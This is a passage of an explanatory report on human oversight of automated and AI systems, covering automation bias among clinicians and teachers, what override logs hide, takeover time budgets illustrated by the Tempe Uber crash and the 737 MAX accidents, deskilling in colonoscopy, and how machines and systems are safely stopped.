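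Because the checklist nearly gave teachers the answer, the experiment mainly tested whether they were willing to change a mark rather than whether they could find an error. Teachers have no such list in real grading. They also grade hundreds of scripts, and a single exercise can't show whether they would learn to distrust a harsh grader after the tenth script.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments come closer to testing both. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the one with the largest effect, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

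| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled scans right. However, the table compares wrong advice only with right advice, not with no advice, and some of those scans may have been hard for anyone to read.

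Training doctors to use AI did not remove the problem in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

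Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who also received flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. Only half of the second group's cases contained deliberate errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the second group was right on about 62 per cent of the cases with errors. We can't tell how many of those they would have got right without ChatGPT, because no group worked without it.

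A Spanish simulation shows why it matters to compare doctors' decisions with and without sight of the AI's suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. An AI assistant listened in and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of the consultations. When its leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of cases. When it was wrong and hidden, the doctor still made the same mistake in 38.8 per cent.

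So most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would probably have happened without the AI. The remaining 17 points could be automation bias, but with so few cases the difference wasn't statistically significant. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6 per cent of consultations) than without it (62.3 per cent). However, the doctors without the assistant also had no reference books or search engine, so the comparison favours the assistant. At least one of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

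Doctors also fail to benefit from an AI that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A hospital that looked only at this trial would conclude that its doctors trusted the model too little, though it would conclude the opposite if it looked only at how they handled wrong advice.

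Doctors may miss an AI's errors even when they can see how their patients fare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those hardly sensitive to it. Doctors treated the patients one after another and saw each result. Both groups of patients responded equally, but the doctors generally kept trusting the classification. In a second experiment the treatment didn't work on anyone, and the doctors failed to realise that either.

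Warnings about specific cases have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such warnings on 72 doctors. All could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating and the light from the verdicts of three other language models. The doctors given this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

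That is a useful gain, but the other models did part of the checking for the overseer. If all four models make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong answer and the doctor may check even less. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies that distinguished correct from incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice often lowered performance, but people followed it less often than correct advice, and experts were harder to mislead. Clinicians can therefore tell good outputs from bad ones to some extent, which means that their d′, as used in the section on overrides, is above zero.

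### What an override rate hides

Few deployers run experiments like these. What they usually have is a log of how often staff changed the output. If the log shows that staff override 2 per cent of outputs, the system may be excellent or the staff may not be looking. These two invented offices each process 1,000 outputs:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 16 | 11 |
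| Correct outputs overridden | 4 | 9 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 11% |
| Wrong outputs left standing | 4 | 89 |

The logs look identical because they omit the outputs that staff accepted, which is where the offices differ. The remedy that takes the least work is to draw a random sample of accepted cases and have someone decide them again without seeing the output. In 100 such cases, office B would find about nine errors and office A probably none.

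Recording what the reviewer thought before seeing the output also helps. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* did this for 1,300 assessments of ear images. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of them. They then adopted the AI's answer in 395 cases, and the final diagnosis was right in 96 per cent of those. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, they were right only 32 per cent of the time. The clinicians would have done better to accept the AI's answer more often, although a manager who saw only that they accepted it in four disagreements out of five might suspect rubber-stamping.

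The right override rate also depends on who is reviewing. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, consultants were right in 45 per cent of their disagreements with the AI and junior doctors in 33 per cent. A target that suited the consultants would make the juniors override the AI too often.

Asking reviewers whether they notice errors is a poor substitute for this kind of data, because it is easier to know that a system makes mistakes than to know which outputs are wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 82 per cent of people who got no warning said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes. Their average estimate of the error rate, 20.5 per cent, did not differ significantly from that of people who had been warned.

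Time stamps showing that reviewers approved files faster than anyone could read them are good evidence of inattention. Long review times don't prove that reviewers checked effectively, though, because Recchia and colleagues' participants spent 20 minutes on an answer and still grew more confident in its errors.

### Records from welfare, prisons, policing and bail

Published override rates from government tools are scarce, mostly several years old and not strictly comparable.

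| Tool | Reviewer | Share of outputs changed or not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Polish system for sorting job seekers | Employment office adviser | Under 1% |
| RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia | Prison staff | 3.2% |
| VioGén, which rates the risk of repeat domestic violence in Spain | Police officer | About 5% |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores child-neglect reports in Pennsylvania | Call screener | About a third |

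The Polish figure comes from the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group that studied the system in 2015. Since some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, the low rate is weak evidence of how good the sorting was.

La Vanguardia, a Spanish newspaper, reported the RisCanvi figure in 2021. The figure could mean that prison staff find the ratings sound, or that they don't want to be held responsible for releasing someone the system rated dangerous. To find out which, the prison service would have to compare reoffending after overrides with reoffending after accepted ratings. The comparison would still be incomplete, because a prisoner who stays inside has no chance to reoffend.

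The New York Times reported in 2024 that police accepted VioGén's risk score about 95 per cent of the time. It also reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of whom it had rated at negligible or low risk. Those are terrible misses, and officers' review of the scores did not prevent them. But we can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because the system puts very many women in the lower categories and killings are rare. A fair test would also count the women whom police protected because of a high score.

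The Department for Work and Pensions' published count covers cases in which staff agreed with the model. Over three years, they refused 7,000 flagged requests for advances. To calculate an override rate, we would also need the number of flagged requests that staff paid, and to judge that rate we would need to know how many of those paid requests were fraudulent.

Researchers have made the most progress studying overrides in bail decisions, where American judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can depart from it. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed the court date, so in a 2023 study Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges of differing leniency who handle similar cases. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm,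 apparently because they made better use of information it lacked and reacted less to striking but uninformative details. An average override rate for the whole court would not show this difference between judges.

### Where review did remove errors

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, accidentally tested whether its call screeners catch errors in a risk-scoring tool. When someone reports suspected child neglect, the tool gives the screener a risk score, and the screener decides whether to recommend an investigation. For some time after the launch, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families.

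De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been and published their comparison in 2020. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They missed some wrong scores, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so a badly wrong score could conflict with what they already knew.

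A later study of the same county, by Cheng and colleagues in 2022, found that the tool acting alone would have sent Black children for investigation at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. Screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. This shows that their disagreements with the tool weren't random, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was right.

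A much larger study, by Eisemann and colleagues (2025), covered 463,094 women in Germany's breast screening programme, where two radiologists read each scan and a conference settles doubtful cases. Some of the radiologists used an AI that marked scans as normal or raised an alert. These radiologists sent some of the scans marked normal to the conference anyway, which led to about 1,900 recalls and the discovery of 20 cancers. Alerts on scans that a radiologist had read as clear led to 541 recalls and the discovery of 204 cancers.

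Reviewers therefore caught cancers that the AI had missed, with about 95 recalls for each one. The AI caught ten times as many cancers that reviewers had missed, with far fewer recalls. Together they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the group read without AI, and recalled no more women. Radiologists could choose whether to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, also found more cancers with AI support, 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0.

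A smaller trial at Stanford shows in more detail how doctors correct a language model. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, a Google system. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1 per cent of the assisted ones and 24.3 per cent of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8 per cent of the assisted assessments and 37.4 per cent of the unassisted ones.

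AMIE had only the written test reports, while the cardiologists also had the scans and traces. In one case it described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another it concluded that one of two conflicting measurements of heart function must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had been treated between the two tests, so both measurements were right.

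The cardiologists reported invented findings or similar errors in about 8 per cent of cases, but the trial didn't measure how many they missed. It shows that AI improved these doctors' work, but not whether the doctors improved on the AI's, because it didn't compare the assisted cardiologists with AMIE alone.

In all of these settings, the reviewers had evidence that the system lacked or had not used properly, such as a caller's account, a second reading of the scan or a patient's chart. They judged the kind of case they handled every week, and they could settle a doubt without simply overruling the system, for example by asking a supervisor, calling a conference or questioning the AI. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's law and surgery answers had plenty of time but no expertise. The Greek teachers had expertise and the right answer in front of them, but corrected only about half of the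 error in the mark. Reviewers therefore probably need better information, but someone also has to check that they use it.

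## Watching a running system and taking over in time

The reviewers in the last section judged finished outputs, and each case was on hold until they decided. A safety driver in a self-driving car, or a pilot with the autopilot on, watches a system that keeps acting, so even a correct decision can come too late to help.

### The time budget

An intervention prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to stop < time to harm

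The time to harm runs from the moment the hazard becomes detectable to the moment it would do damage if nobody intervened.

A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 30 metres per second. If the driver needs 3 seconds to press the brake after a warning, the car travels 90 metres before braking begins. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres. The warning therefore has to come when the hazard is at least 165 metres away, which is 5.5 seconds at full speed. Braking lasts 5 seconds but accounts for only 2.5 of those 5.5 seconds, because a car slowing steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would at full speed.

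The 3 seconds is the least certain of these figures. Researchers have measured takeover times, mostly in driving simulators, by sounding an alert and timing the driver's response. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, and slower when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. In a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. The median was about 6 seconds if they had been reading.

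| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s (fastest average in the pooled studies) | 21 m | 96 m |
| 2.7 s (average across those studies) | 81 m | 156 m |
| 3 s (the example) | 90 m | 165 m |
| 6 s (median after reading, no urgency) | 180 m | 255 m |
| 26 s (slowest driver, no urgency) | 780 m | 855 m |

The last two rows probably overstate how much time drivers need in an emergency, and the average for all studies probably understates it, because people in a simulator expect something to happen. An average is also the wrong figure to design for, since many drivers are slower. A driver who has taken the wheel may still not have proper control of the car. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after a handover.

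All these times are measured from an alert. If the system doesn't detect its own failure, the person must first notice it without an alert, and that can take far longer than the rest of the takeover.

Slowing the system down is often easier than getting the person to take over faster. At 54 km/h, a vehicle needs only 64 metres for the same 3-second takeover and the same braking.

### Why people notice late

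Attention falls during long, uneventful watches. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, showed this in 1948 after radar operators had missed submarines during the war. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each half-hour after that.

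Drivers of partly automated cars become less attentive over weeks as well as minutes. In a 2020 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, and MIT followed 20 drivers for a month. Drivers whose cars both steered and kept their distance from the car ahead were more than twice as likely at the end as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They had learned that the system rarely needed them, so tiredness probably wasn't the only cause.

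People miss rare targets more often, even in short tasks. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe's group traced most of the increase to the criterion rather than to d′ (the measures from the section on overrides). People could still tell images with a tool from those without, but they needed more evidence before they reported one.

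So an overseer catches a smaller share of errors as a system improves, though the improvement can still be worth having. If those miss rates applied to an AI system, cutting its errors from 100 to 10 in 1,000 outputs would cut the undetected ones from 16 to 3. But the deployer would be wrong to assume that the overseer still catches the same share of errors as before.

Reliable automation makes people worse at noticing its failures when they have other work to do. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simple simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring the system was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. In 2023, Kunar and Watson found a similar reliance on computer aids among people reading mammograms,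 who missed more cancers when the aid failed to flag them. Strongly warning people beforehand that the aid could make mistakes reduced this reliance, but a milder warning did not.

People outside the control loop also lose track of the situation, even if they are looking at it. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with software that helped people choose a driving route. When the software failed, people who had left every decision to it took longer to choose than those who had made decisions themselves. The people who had relied on the software had registered the facts on the screen about as well, but understood less of what those facts meant. A 2025 study led by Nataliya Kosmyna at MIT found something similar with writing. Of 18 people who had just written an essay with ChatGPT, 15 couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their essay, compared with 2 of 18 who had written unaided.

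### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and one operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

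| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down to where the phone was |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
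| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but suppresses braking for one second and gives no warning | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds a warning and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software had the pedestrian in view for 5.6 seconds but didn't correctly predict her path. Every time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

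Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. If the strongest braking the software allowed couldn't prevent a crash, the software wouldn't use it even to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the system wasn't designed to alert the operator when the emergency began. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful. Nineteen minutes earlier on the same trip, the operator had taken 3 seconds to respond to an alert.

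The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start braking and still avoid the crash. This estimate seems cautious because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time available. The car would have covered only about half as much distance in those 2.1 seconds as it would have without braking, so the driver probably had about a second longer to react. A person who was already watching the road had a good chance of stopping in time.

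The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's weak supervision and its failure to deal with operators' complacency. About five months before the crash, the company had replaced its two-person crews with single operators. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year.

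Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the rest. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it kept the Volvo system on, put a second person in the car and limited the speed to 25 mph.

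Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The Tempe operator could have prevented the crash until about a second before it happened. But Uber had given one person a task that research had long shown people do badly, and hardly checked whether that person was doing it.

### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

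The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were paying attention and had minutes to respond, but they struggled to understand what was wrong in that time.

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which was not AI. It pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could counter it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again 5 seconds after they released the switches. To stop it from acting again, they had to move two cutout switches. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

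The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares the crews' responses, as described in the preliminary accident reports, with the responses Boeing had assumed when it assessed the danger.

| What Boeing assumed | What the crews faced |
|---|---|
| Pilots would easily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement | The same false reading also set off a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings |
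| They would at once trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the controls | Both crews trimmed the nose up, and MCAS pushed it down again about 5 seconds later |
| If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure and use the cutout switches | The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling to hold it level |

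Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS controls) directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots got the nose-down movement without the accompanying alarms. On the Ethiopian flight, a recorded voice would also have called out "Don't sink". According to HeraldNet, the NTSB's aviation safety director, Dana Schulze, said that Boeing's simulator tests had never covered the situation the crews really faced.

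On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew showed that the response Boeing had assumed was possible. They faced the same fault, countered several nose-down movements, worked out what was happening and used the cutout switches, then flew on with manual trim and landed safely. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately, and even this crew took longer.

Telling pilots about the danger didn't prevent the second crash. In November 2018, the US aviation regulator described the symptoms in an emergency directive and told crews to leave the switches in the cutout position. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But flight data from about 32 seconds before impact suggest the switches were back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. Regulators grounded the aircraft after this crash.

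Moving a switch takes about a second, but the crew must first work out which switch to move, and Boeing's analysis allowed almost no time for that. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test this step with every alarm that a fault would set off. It also called for displays that show pilots which action to take first.

### Whether automation removes the skill needed to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the person who is supposed to back it up. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for years is no longer experienced. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than ordinary work requires. Bainbridge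 added that early operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned by hand, which their successors would never acquire. The most reliable systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

Evidence from pilots supports part of this argument. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues gradually removed the automation while 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Haslbeck and Hoermann found in 2016 that manual control also deteriorates in pilots who rarely practise it.

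The best-known test with an AI system comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of patients examined without AI (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

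Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a comment reported by Healthcare in Europe, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Others doubted that AI was the cause. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. The centre with the highest detection rate also had the largest drop, perhaps partly because its earlier rate was high by chance.

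Another result in the same study makes deskilling a less convincing explanation. When doctors used the AI in those three months, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than before they had the tool. If they had lost skill only when working without AI, the AI-assisted rate should have been at least as high as the old unassisted rate. Either the doctors had become less careful even when using the AI, or something else had lowered detection in both groups.

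A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
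| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors had a statistically significant gain with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results after the AI was removed were about the same as before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the estimate ranges from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish study's estimate of a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma is outside that range.

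The two results could both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors may have picked up a habit of waiting for the marker rather than lost the ability to see adenomas. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, which both teams cite, doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on, which fits this explanation.

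A temporary habit can be as dangerous as a lost skill for an overseer, because the overseer has to take over as soon as the automation fails. But neither study tested a sudden failure. The Polish study also covered only the first few months of use, whereas Bainbridge was writing about years. The Polish team later described its work as hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about the study.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply shift their effort to tasks the AI doesn't do, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. That seems sensible whichever explanation is right, because a hospital that measures its doctors only with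 the AI on can't tell how well they would do without it.

### Which tasks leave enough time

People usually have enough time to step in when the decision can wait for them. A benefits officer can phone a claimant before any money goes out, and a radiologist can look at a scan again. A moving system can also leave enough time if it alerts the operator early and moves to a safer state while it waits for them to take over. Uber's cars, for example, sounded an alert before they reached the edge of their mapped area and slowed down if the operator didn't respond, so an operator who took 10 seconds would have caused a delay rather than a crash.

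People don't have enough time to take over when a hazard appears suddenly and the system can't slow down by itself. If an obstacle comes into view 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 108 km/h, and the car needs 75 metres to brake, the driver has 0.8 seconds to notice, understand, decide and act. Training can't reliably make drivers react that fast, so the deployer has to lower the speed, enable the system to detect hazards from farther away or rely on automatic braking.

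Deployers are most likely to misjudge the time for the tasks in between. The 2 to 4 seconds in Tempe were probably enough for someone who was already driving, but not for someone whose attention had drifted after 19 minutes of watching. The 737 MAX crews had several minutes, which would have been plenty if they had known at once what the fault was.

A deployer should therefore base the time budget on how long a slow overseer needs after a long quiet spell and with every alarm sounding, rather than on the average time of an alert volunteer. If the system can fail without raising an alarm, the budget must also include the longest time the overseer is likely to look away. If the total exceeds the time to harm, the overseer is not a safeguard, and the deployer needs one that works without them.

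## Bringing a system to a halt in a safe state

An overseer who notices a fault in time still has to stop the system without causing new harm. The AI Act requires a stop button, but the button alone is not enough, because cases keep arriving after the system stops and somebody has to handle them another way.

Perez divides a stop into four questions:

- What can people interrupt, how fast, and with what side effects?
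- Who may interrupt it?
- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts in the decision?

How many errors justify stopping a system is a separate question from whose error reports count. A benefits office might decide that twelve confirmed errors in 100 cases are enough to switch off its model. It must still decide whether to count only errors reported by its own analysts, or also those reported by a charity that helps claimants.

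### The button at Davis station

All four questions seem easy to answer for an escalator. The steps can stop immediately, anyone may press the stop button, the danger is visible and nobody needs training to recognise it.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that more than 22 minutes passed before staff reached him. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21, and the man died ten days later.

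Two riders tried to help, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. They may not have noticed the button, or may have thought that only staff could use it. In a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, the transit authority stressed that anyone can press it, and it then ran a campaign to remind riders. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and a fellow rider pressed the button (Elevator World, 2026). The woman hurt her hand. The campaign may have helped, but so may the news coverage of the death.

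Staff can be quicker when their job includes watching for trouble. In one case, a station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after someone fell (Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection*, 2026).

Making an escalator's stop button prominent carries a risk, because a sudden stop can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once did not advertise its buttons for fear of pranks, and put up signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. The rule for weighing errors in overrides applies here too. If leaving a trapped person is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, a rider should press the button when they think there is at least about a 1 per cent chance that someone is trapped.

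### How machines stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. Schneider Electric, which sells emergency-stop equipment, gives the definitions of categories 0 and 1 on its product page.

| Stop category | What the controls do | Machine example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts at once | A small conveyor belt that friction stops almost immediately |
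| 1 | Brake under power, then cut the power | A saw with a heavy blade that would otherwise keep spinning |
| 2 | Brake under power and leave the power on | A robot arm that holds a part still between two operations |

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a machine, but it removes the means of braking. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a category 2 stop leaves the machine able to move again.

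ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop. The principles below draw on summaries from iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* and ANSI, the American standards body.

- One human action is enough. Along a conveyor, a worker can pull a rope that runs its full length.
- The stop works at all times and overrides other functions. A worker can stop a press in the middle of an automatic cycle.
- It must not disable other protection. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet has to keep the magnet on, or the stop will drop the load.
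- It must not make it harder to free someone. Workers may need to turn the rollers of a printing press backwards to release a hand.
- It lasts until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. Releasing the button on a robot's enclosure only makes a restart possible.
- Each button has a defined span of control. One on a packing line might stop the sealer and the belt that feeds it but leave the fume extraction on.

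Under ISO (2015), the emergency stop is a backup to guards and other safeguards, not a substitute for them. The standard's scope excludes machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

Software can easily break the rule about resets. If an officer switches off a fraud model in the afternoon and a scheduled job restarts it at midnight, the officer has only paused the model, not halted it in the sense of ISO 13850.

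### Why a plant needs an order and a train needs a message

In a chemical reactor that produces heat, cutting all the power stops the cooling pump but not the reaction. The temperature then rises, the reaction speeds up, and the vessel may burst. Operators might instead stop the feed, keep the cooling and the stirrer running until the reaction dies down, and then release the pressure. The right order depends on the process, so engineers work it out in advance.

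Plants also have layers of protection in case the operators fail. Perez lists an alarm that an operator must respond to, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment. Engineers commonly design the automatic shutdown so that losing power or signal moves the process towards its safe state.

Each layer depends on somebody or something recognising the danger. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, but the operators blamed a familiar build-up of water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

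California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown and give the qualified operator in charge of the unit authority to order one. This covers cases where a worker smells a leak but doesn't know the shutdown sequence, and the operator who knows it is in a control room. A deployer could copy this arrangement by letting any benefits officer call for a halt and naming the person who must respond to the call.

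A stopped train is an obstacle to the next one. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book therefore required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing detonators on the rail on the way. These small charges exploded under the wheels of a following train, whose driver then had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Crews can now clip a wire across the rails, which makes the signalling system register that stretch of track as occupied and turn the signals behind the train to danger.

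A passenger alarm on a modern British train applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, because a tunnel is a bad place to evacuate a burning train. This is sensible, but passengers need to know that somebody has heard them. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, the alarm worked as designed, but the passengers who pulled it saw little or no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

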